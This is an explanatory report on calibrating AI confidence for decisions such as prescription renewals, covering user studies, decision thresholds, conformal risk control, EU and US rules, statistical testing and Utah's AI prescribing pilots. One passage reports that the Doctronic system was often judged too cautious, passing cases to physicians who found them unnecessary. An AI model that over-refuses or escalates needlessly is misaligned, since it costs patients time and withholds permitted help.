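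This group's calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Leaving aside a small overall bias, a stated 90% corresponded to a real frequency of about 65% at the start and 77% at the end. Accuracy improved by about three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. People seem to have learned from the cautious display to be less sure in general, but not which cells were hard to classify. The recalibrated figures were right for an AI that was 94% accurate, but novices who were about 70% accurate would have been wrong to copy them.

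The final test took place in the same session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. According to the study, the result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. The study recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and saying openly when a display has been altered for teaching.

Overstating the AI's confidence improved results in one experiment, and understating it improved results in the other. Each distortion corrected a bias specific to one group of users, so the two experiments do not support a general policy of miscalibration. People with different biases use a general-purpose assistant, so a distorted confidence figure that corrects one user's mistake would add to another's. Miscalibration would also leave hospitals without an accurate probability for their own calculations.

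### When two useful judgements are hard to combine

The physician also has information that the AI lacks. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a sensible person may be unable to combine their own information effectively with the AI's confidence, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. A sensible person here is one who never becomes less willing to act when the AI's confidence or their own goes up.

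Suppose a clinic has 400 patients, with 100 in each row of this table.

| AI's confidence that renewal is safe | Physician's confidence that it is safe | Share for whom it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | 10% |
| 40% | High | 70% |
| 60% | Low | 80% |
| 60% | High | 40% |

The AI is calibrated, because renewal is safe for 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of safe renewal, and for 60% of those it gives a 60% chance. The physician's confidence is also informative, because renewal is safe for 55% of the patients the physician is confident about and for 45% of the others.

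If every right decision scores one point, the best rule is to renew when exactly one of the two has the higher confidence. This scores 90 + 70 + 80 + 60 = 300, but it means refusing renewal when both have the higher confidence. Perhaps these patients' records look reassuring because nobody has tested their kidneys lately. A physician who hasn't seen the table would be unlikely to guess this. The best sensible rule is to renew unless both have the lower confidence, which scores 280.

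The theorem shows that calibration cannot rule this out, but not that it happens often. The proposed remedy is to align the AI's confidence with the person's, meaning that when either one's confidence rises and the other's doesn't fall, the true probability must not fall. Multicalibration achieves this if the cases are grouped by the person's level of confidence.

In the clinic, the system would first ask how confident the physician is. If the physician's confidence is low, the system would replace its 40% with 10% and its 60% with 80%. If it is high, the system would replace 40% with 70% and 60% with 40%. A physician who follows the new figures, renewing when they are above 50%, scores the full 300. The clinic needs enough past cases at each level to estimate these figures. The physician also has to know that the new figure already takes their opinion into account, or they may count that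 opinion twice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined earlier data on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. On every task, people with AI advice distinguished the two possible outcomes better than people without it. They did better than the AI alone only on identifying cities, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. Because these were four different tasks, something other than alignment could explain this.

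The same researchers therefore ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. In the first three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied its alignment by skewing which cards people saw.

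When people's first guess was the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with the likelier colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. A fourth group saw the same kind of skewed cards as the worst-aligned group, but with corrected AI confidence. The correction improved final guesses by only about two points. It reduced the largest misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, so a more precise correction might help more. So far, there is stronger evidence that alignment matters than that this correction helps much.

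### Physicians and a wrong classification

Hospitals often expect physicians to catch an AI system's mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice such mistakes from their own patients' outcomes. The two experiments included 223 people who said they were physicians, recruited through an online survey platform. Each participant decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

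In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Participants rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Label | Share treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
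|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, so their mistake was overrating the drug for the "highly sensitive" patients. Their own choices helped to hide this mistake, because they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated and so had few to compare with the treated ones. Because the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug more often, about 65% of them would recover, compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" group, which would make the false label seem true.

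That cannot explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. There, the physicians' ratings were far too high even for the patients they treated less often. Vinas and colleagues note that people tend to credit a useless treatment when they use it often and most patients recover anyway.

The AI in these experiments gave labels without confidence figures, so the results do not show that physicians ignore accurate ones. Following the labels at first was reasonable, because physicians usually work with classifications that others have tested, and here they knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI. It is more troubling that their ratings still followed the labels after 60 outcomes. A hospital should not assume that its physicians will notice a faulty system during ordinary work, since they see fewer cases than the hospital's records contain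 and their own decisions affect what they see.

### Comparing the pair with each alone

To find out whether a system helps people make decisions, researchers have to compare the person alone, the system alone and the two together on the same kind of cases. Calibration tests and trust questionnaires don't measure the decisions people make with a system. The data that Vodrahalli and colleagues collected before they exaggerated the advice show why all three comparisons are needed.

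| Task | Person alone | Person with advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| City in a photograph | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The first two columns show that people did better with advice than without it on every task, but on average they would have done better still by always following it.

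Which comparison matters depends on whether the system could decide without a physician. If the law requires a physician to decide, the hospital needs to know whether physicians do better with the system than without it. If the system could renew prescriptions by itself, as in Utah's pilot, the state also needs to know whether a physician's review makes its decisions better or worse.

Accuracy is enough for comparing guesses about paintings, where all mistakes are equally bad, but a comparison of prescription decisions has to count harm. As before, a harmful renewal counts as four units of harm and a needless hold as one. A physician who makes 20 of each without the system does 100 units of harm. If the same physician makes 25 harmful renewals and five needless holds with the system, accuracy improves because there are ten fewer mistakes, but the harm rises to 105 units.

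## Setting the level of confidence at which to rely on AI

Saying that a harmful renewal is four times as bad as a needless hold already fixes how confident the physician should be before renewing. Suppose that, compared with not acting, following right advice gains $B$ and following wrong advice costs $C$. If the advice has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected result of following it is $pB - (1-p)C$, which is above zero exactly when

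$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

This level is the trust threshold for the decision. In the clinic, a correct renewal gains one unit by avoiding a needless hold. If a harmful renewal loses four units, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If it loses 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $C$ to $B$. Solving the same formula for $C$, with $B$ set to one, gives the points that Kalai and colleagues would deduct for a wrong answer.

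Engineers and physicians both worked out this threshold decades ago. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline, or "reject", a case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version of the problem in which errors and rejections each carry a penalty and the system should minimise the expected total. Compared with a right answer, declining forgoes the gain $B$ and an error loses $B + C$. The system should therefore decline whenever the chance of error is above $B/(B+C)$, which is the same as declining whenever the chance of being right is below $C/(B+C)$.

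### Accepting, checking or ignoring advice

The physician can also check the advice, for instance by ordering the kidney test. Suppose a check catches every error and reduces the result by $k$ whether or not the advice is right. The expected result of checking is then $pB - k$, because the physician follows the advice only when it is right. Checking is better than ignoring the advice when $p$ is above $k/B$. Following the advice unchecked is better than checking only when $p$ is above $1 - k/C$.

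With $B = 1$, $C = 19$ and $k = 0.2$, the physician should ignore the advice below 20%, check it between 20% and about 98.9%, and accept it unchecked above that. At 95%, following the advice unchecked and ignoring it both have an expected result of zero, while checking it has an expected result of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 units. As the stakes rise, the upper level moves towards 100% and the lower one stays the same. If $k$ is above 0.95, checking is never worthwhile, and the single threshold of 95% applies again.

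In medicine the idea goes back to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), which considers a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, depending on how likely the patient is to have a disease. The physician withholds treatment if that probability is below the "testing" threshold, treats without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and orders the test if it falls between them. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

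Real checks miss things. If a check catches a share $s$ of wrong advice and mistakenly rejects a share $f$ of right advice, it is worth making when

$$\frac{k+(1-s)C}{(1-f)B+(1-s)C} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{sC-k}{sC+fB}.$$

The table uses the same costs as before and assumes that the check never rejects right advice.

| Share of errors the check catches | Ignore the advice below | Accept it unchecked above |
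|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 72% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 92% | 97.9% |

If the check misses one error in ten, the upper confidence level hardly changes, but the lower one rises from 20% to 72%. This is because doubtful advice contains many errors, and each missed error means a loss of 19 units. A check that catches fewer than about 21% of errors isn't worth 0.2 units at any level of confidence.

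The share $s$ must refer to the errors this system makes. A physician who checks the assistant against the same outdated guideline it relied on will miss every error that guideline caused, however good they are at spotting a wrong dose.

$B$ and $C$ also have to be defined carefully. *The threshold model revisited* points out that the classic model counts outcomes twice when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent. Similar double counting can happen with AI advice. If a renewal counts as "wrong" whenever the patient later has a stroke, $C$ can't be the full harm of a stroke, because some of those patients would have had one anyway.

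### A limit for the whole system

Hospitals and regulators often set a limit for a system as a whole, such as a maximum share of wrong answers. This limit can conflict with the threshold for a single case. Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 prescription renewals, with 99.5% confidence in 400, 98% in 300, 90% in 200 and 60% in 100. The clinic lets it answer only at or above a chosen confidence level and holds the rest. A right answer again gains one unit and a wrong one loses 19.

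| Lowest confidence allowed | Cases answered | Share of answers wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 400 | 0.5% | 360 |
| 98% | 700 | 1.1% | 540 |
| 90% | 900 | 3.1% | 340 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 6.8% | −360 |

The clinic gains most when the system answers 700 cases, all of them above the 95% threshold. A rule that at most 4% of answers may be wrong would let it answer 900. Answering the extra 200 cases would lose 200 units, but the overall error rate would stay within the limit because so many of the other answers are safe. With a 1% limit, the system would answer only 400 cases and the clinic would forgo 180 units. If the clinic can also make perfect checks at 0.2 units each, it does best by checking the 600 less certain cases, which raises the net gain to 774 units, provided it has the staff for 600 checks.

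The accuracy the clinic gains by using the system's answers in fewer cases depends on discrimination, which is how well the system's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A calibrated system that gave all 1,000 cases a confidence of 93.2% would also make 68 errors in total, but the clinic could use none of its answers at a threshold of 95%.

Chow showed that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how often it declines to answer. Lowering the cut-off from 98% to 90% adds 200 cases, a tenth of which should be wrong, so the clinic can predict 20 more errors before seeing any outcomes. This works only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.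 That would suit the earlier system, whose advice at 95% stated confidence was right 91% of the time for renewing and 99% of the time for stopping. The clinic could require a higher stated confidence for renewals.

### When the costs are not settled

A clinic may not agree on how bad a harmful renewal is. Decision-curve analysis, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, compares policies over a whole range of thresholds. Let $t$ be the risk of reduced kidney function at which the clinic starts to hold prescriptions. Among $N$ patients, a policy that holds $TP$ prescriptions rightly and $FP$ needlessly has a net benefit of

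$$\frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The last fraction is an exchange rate. At a threshold of 20%, one needless hold counts a quarter as much as one harmful renewal avoided. A decision curve plots the net benefit against $t$, next to the curves for holding everyone's prescription and holding nobody's. For the 400 kidney patients, two points on each curve are:

| Policy | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
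|---|---|---|
| Hold everyone's prescription | 0.263 | 0.125 |
| Follow forecaster B (calibrated) | 0.263 | 0.219 |
| Follow forecaster C (overconfident) | 0.224 | 0.219 |
| Hold nobody's prescription | 0 | 0 |

Using forecaster C is worse than holding every patient's prescription at any threshold between 1% and 10%, but better at thresholds above 10%. Clinic members who disagree about how harmful each kind of error is can therefore still adopt forecaster C if they all set the threshold above 10%. The analysis requires data on patients whose outcomes are known.

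### Conformal risk control

Once a hospital has chosen a maximum failure rate, it has to find a setting that meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a method that works even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated. The system needs a dial $\lambda$ that makes it more cautious, and each case needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the dial goes up. The hospital takes $n$ past cases with known answers, calculates their average loss $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ at each setting, and picks the least cautious setting for which

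$$\frac{n\hat{R}(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. The added 1 treats the next case as if it will turn out as badly as possible. The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 past cases and a limit of 10%, the average loss on those cases must not exceed 9.91%. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 past cases, and with exactly 99 the system may not have lost anything on any of them.

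One of their tests used a program that marks the pixels in an image that it classifies as part of a gut polyp. The loss is the share of the polyp that the program misses, so it never rises as the program marks more pixels. The researchers used 1,000 images to set how readily the program marks pixels, with a loss limit of 10%, and measured the loss on 781 others. They repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the images. The loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

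That spread matters to a hospital that sets the dial only once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over the past cases as well as the new one. Many of the 1,000 divisions must have had a loss above 10%, though some of the variation comes from measuring the loss on only 781 images. The guarantee doesn't apply separately to particular groups of patients either.

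It also requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the new case could just as well have been any of the old ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this may not hold in practice. An older group of patients or a new version of the vendor's model would violate this assumption, and the hospital would have to reset the confidence level using new cases.

*CARE* (2026) uses the method to limit invented statements in AI-written medical summaries. Limiting omissions requires choosing two settings at once, so the paper uses a different procedure for that, which tests combinations in a fixed order.

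Abstention causes a further difficulty, because the share of wrong answers doesn't always fall when a system answers fewer questions. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 99% confidence, two of them wrong, and 100 at 98%, all of them right. Raising the cut-off to exclude the second group doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%. The original method can fail by any amount in such cases. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a weaker guarantee for the natural rule of choosing the lowest cut-off at which past answers met the limit. It depends on how stable that choice is. Rank the past cases by confidence, and let $K$ be the largest number of places the cut-off would move if one case were removed. If the system answers a share $q$ of cases, its error rate among them exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

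$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{(n+1)\,q}.$$

The paper omits $q$ from this bound, but its own inequality must be divided by $q$ to give the error rate among answered cases. If the limit is 5%, there are 999 past cases, $K$ averages three and the system answers 70% of cases, up to about 5.8% of its answers could be wrong. $K$ is usually small when the system ranks its answers well.

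### Who decides how bad a mistake is

Each of these methods needs someone to set the costs or the limit. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the expert should do this. Richard Rudner observed in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and if it is right, scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

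Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the choice to the people who face the decision. The same claim may be used in many decisions, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. For example, a doctor might need to know that a patient's kidneys work normally before prescribing a blood-pressure tablet or a dose of chemotherapy. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% still accepts the claim that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey, though, held that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about that degree.

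A calibrated assistant seems well suited to Jeffrey's division of labour. Suppose it gives a renewal a 90% chance of being right. A patient for whom a wrong renewal is four times as bad as a needless hold has a threshold of 80% and should renew. A patient for whom it is 19 times as bad has a threshold of 95% and should not renew. Both patients can use the 90% figure, but a bare recommendation to renew would be right only for the first. Few patients could name their threshold, but a physician can ask how many needless holds they would accept to avoid one harmful renewal.

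Heather Douglas revived Rudner's side of the argument in 2000, pointing out that scientists make choices with the same kind of risk long before they report a probability. In a study of dioxin, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed tumours, and how they classified the borderline slides affected how dangerous dioxin appeared. AI developers make similar choices, as Epic did when it defined sepsis by billing codes. Adjusting the threshold later doesn't undo these choices.

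Douglas seems right about these earlier choices, but they don't defeat Jeffrey's proposal where the developer states the definition and the user can judge whether it fits. The proposal fails more often because much software never gives the user a number for its confidence. An assistant that declines below some level of confidence, an alarm that sounds above one, and a program that renews prescriptions automatically all apply a threshold that somebody else chose. A company loses customers when its assistant declines too often and may face lawsuits when it is wrong, but the patient bears neither loss. Hospitals should at least be able to see the threshold and change it.

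### Perfection, the average professional or the real alternative

A limit for a whole system also depends on what people compare the system with. Suppose an AI system makes 15 harmful mistakes per 1,000 renewal requests, and physicians with full records make 10. Among patients who can't get an appointment and go without their drug, 40 in 1,000 come to similar harm. The system is imperfect and does worse than the average physician, but it is much better than what patients who can't get an appointment have now.

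Requiring AI to be perfect in general is hard to defend, since physicians aren't perfect either. It makes more sense to require that AI never make particular mistakes that a simple rule can prevent, such as renewing a drug known to harm a foetus when the patient is recorded as pregnant.

Comparing a system with the average professional is more natural when it would take over a professional's work, but the comparison has to use the same cases. A system that answers only the 700 easiest of 1,000 renewals and gets 1.1% of them wrong may look better than physicians who get 3% of all 1,000 wrong, but the physicians might get only 0.5% of those 700 wrong. The risks can also differ when error rates are equal, because physicians tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas one system may repeat the same mistake for every patient with the same features until somebody notices.

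The third comparison follows from premise 1, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relied on it when it decided not to require health records. The objection is that this comparison accepts a lower standard for people who already have worse care. If cheap AI renewals made it easier to leave clinics understaffed, the care the AI is compared with would get worse, and the AI would look better without having improved.

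For a patient with no doctor, the right comparison is between the system and the care they would otherwise get. A state that licenses the system also needs to consider who will switch to it. An estimated 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor, so about 220 of every 1,000 requests would come from them if everyone used the system equally. At the invented rates above, using the system for only those 220 requests would prevent 5.5 cases of harm. Using it for the other 780 as well would cause 3.9 additional cases, which would cancel most of the benefit. A regulator who compared the system only with going without treatment, or only with a good physician, would miss this effect.

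### What the rules require

The main European and American rules set no figure for accuracy or confidence. The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and for listed uses such as credit scoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version, gives the current wording. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare the system's level of accuracy and how it measured that level. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

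Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain, including the accuracy users can expect, circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. None of the three articles mentions calibration. A provider could apparently declare 95% accuracy without reporting how often the system is right when it states 95% confidence.

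These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards for complying with them were late. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 13 to 15, but it allows the Commission to limit them for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. Most systems on the market before these dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

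In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must advise health professionals, and must let them review the basis of its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The law's conditions are binding, unlike the FDA's guidance on the exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), includes a minor correction issued on 29 January.

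The FDA recommends that developers describe the data, the results of validation studies and the groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely. It also recommends that the software identify its sources, such as a guideline with its date or version, and flag missing patient data. The guidance therefore addresses up-to-date information and personal fit fairly directly, but it includes no minimum accuracy or recommendation to calibrate confidence. An assistant that helps a physician with routine renewals could well be exempt from regulation as a device. Software that gives the same advice directly to the patient would be a device. So would software for urgent decisions, such as a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

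The right threshold depends on the costs, so a single number written into law would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. But the American exemption uses a professional's review instead of a number, and the value of that review depends on how many errors it catches. If physicians miss half of them, the assistant's advice is worth checking only when it is at least 92% likely to be right, at the costs used earlier. Under the guidance, developers are not expected to measure the share of errors that professionals miss, although some may need to test whether professionals can review the recommendations as intended.

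## Testing whether a system meets the level required

A clinic that accepts at most 1% wrong renewals has to find out whether its assistant stays within that limit. A run of 100 cases without a mistake is not enough to show this, because an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time has a 13% chance of handling 100 cases without a mistake.

### What a run of successes proves

If a system fails in a share $p$ of cases, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To see how high the failure rate could plausibly be after a clean run, one looks for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

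$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The clinic with a 1% limit therefore needs about 300 error-free cases. For a mistake that could kill, it might want a rate below 1 in 10,000, which would require about 30,000 error-free cases. At 50 renewals a day, collecting them would take 600 days, and the vendor might well replace the model before then.

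Failures raise the limit quickly. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 10.5 with five. A system that fails twice in 250 cases has an observed failure rate of 0.8%, but its true rate could be as high as 2.5%.

A test should also give a good system a fair chance of passing. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, a clinic could require 59 cases without a failure, but an assistant that fails only 2% of the time would pass that test just 30% of the time. A test of 181 cases that allows up to four failures protects patients equally well, because a system with a 5% failure rate has the same 5% chance of passing either test. The assistant that fails 2% of the time would pass this longer test about 70% of the time.

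### Why 250 cases may count for fewer

The formula treats every case as a separate piece of evidence. But if a patient who renews two prescriptions has kidney disease that nobody has recorded, the system may get both wrong for the same reason. If each patient contributes $m$ cases, and the correlation between failures in the same patient is $\rho$, the cases are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

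independent ones. With two prescriptions per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 250 renewals are worth about 167, and the upper limit rises from 1.2% to 1.8%.

A test can also miss a fault that affects only a rare kind of patient. If a system always gets a particular drug combination wrong, and that combination occurs in one request in 500, a test of 250 requests has a 61% chance of including no patient on it. Even a test that includes one may not reveal that the system fails all of them. The fault causes failures in only 0.2% of all requests, so the rule of three still holds, but the failure rate for patients on that combination is 100%.

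Finally, a test counts only the failures that reviewers notice. If they catch a share $s$ of failures and find none in $n$ cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/(ns)$. With 250 cases and reviewers who catch half the errors, the limit is 2.4%. A hospital could estimate $s$ by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewers' queue and withdrawing them before they reach a pharmacy.

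### The stages of Utah's pilots

Utah lets AI systems take over prescribing in stages, with physicians reviewing less as evidence accumulates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the rules for Doctronic's renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision after the prescription goes to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no score the system must reach.

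According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office has since changed the pilot so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group rather than after 250 in total. The Office must approve each advance. It has also removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

Summaries of the pilot differ on the second phase. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the newer count of 250 per drug class but says sampling of about 10% follows immediately. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes the second phase as a 10% sample. Both leave out the 1,000-patient phase in the signed agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter to the Medical Licensing Board is consistent with the agreement. It describes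 a second phase in which a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after they are issued, with random sampling only in the third. The Office's list of changes to the contract doesn't mention dropping the second phase, so the agreement's version is safer to rely on.

Counting by drug group is an improvement, since 250 renewals of common statins give little evidence of how the system handles blood thinners. But a group can still reach 250 almost entirely on its most popular drugs. Changing the count from patients to prescriptions also weakens the evidence, because one patient can account for several of the 250. Fierce Healthcare quotes Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle saying that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

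A second renewal pilot, for psychiatric drugs, does have pass marks. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the company Legion Health needs more than 98% agreement with clinicians on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000. The first stage therefore allows at most four disagreements. A system that would disagree with clinicians on 3% of requests in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing that stage, and one that would disagree on 1% has about an 11% chance of failing it. The larger second stage helps guard against a lucky pass in the first.

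In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages a little differently. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops". In the last stage, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported injury or disagreement.

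| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals for chronic conditions | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions for acne |
| Review before the prescription goes out | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases | Up to the 500th patient |
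| Agreement needed to leave the first stage | No figure | More than 98% | At least 95% |

A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The requirement that a system miss no hard stops can be tested only on patients who should trigger one. If 5% of patients should, the first 100 include about five, and catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Even 500 patients would include only about 25, and catching all of those would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 11%.

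Testing with invented patients can help. If a tester feeds the system 300 varied descriptions of pregnant patients and it blocks every one, the tester has good evidence about patients described in that way, but not about those who don't mention the pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says outside auditors are to stress-test the guardrails of such pilots. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets auditors vetted by the Office receive de-identified data for this kind of outside validation.

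A 95% pass mark is tolerable partly because Nolla's system can choose only low-stakes skin treatments, such as azelaic acid. It would be far too low for a system that prescribed blood thinners.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory work. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%.

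Other accounts of the pilot give agreement rates of 97% and 99%. All of these figures are compatible, because they measure different things.

| Agreement | Cases | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 500 past urgent-care consultations | The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's |
| 91% | Renewals recommended in the pilot | The first physician found renewal appropriate |
| 97% | The same renewals | Either the first or a second physician did |
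| 69% | Cases passed to a physician in the pilot | The physician agreed that the case needed one |

The 99.2% comes from a study by Doctronic's own team, which the company cited in its application. Deseret News (2026) repeated the company's 99% figure when the state announced the pilot. The study didn't cover prescription renewals, and the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same consultations. The study found no "clinical hallucinations" in the 500 cases, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

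The 97% agreement rate reflects a second review that could only raise it. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician looked at cases in which the first had asked for more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. A second physician might also have objected to some renewals that the first had approved, but the published procedure did not call for checking those. The 91% figure is therefore a more straightforward basis for judging whether one physician's check can be dropped.

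If we also count the cases passed to physicians, the first physician agreed with the system's decision in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). Most of the disagreement there was about the system being too cautious, which takes up patients' time but seldom harms them.

The data come from physicians working for Doctronic, and the sample was small. With 250 recommendations, for example, an observed 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 94%. Utah has begun an independent review. The state's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the average case, but if two competent physicians disagree about one renewal in ten, counting disagreements can't show whether the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 renewals or once in 1,000.

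The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

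The lack of serious incidents is to be expected while a physician approves every prescription, so it is weak evidence of what would happen without that approval.

### What physicians objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board complained in April that it learned of the pilot only after the system was live. When the Board demanded that the pilot be suspended, the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was reviewing every case, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The Department also invited the Board to examine the agreement rates itself. The Board and the Office have since set up a joint working group.

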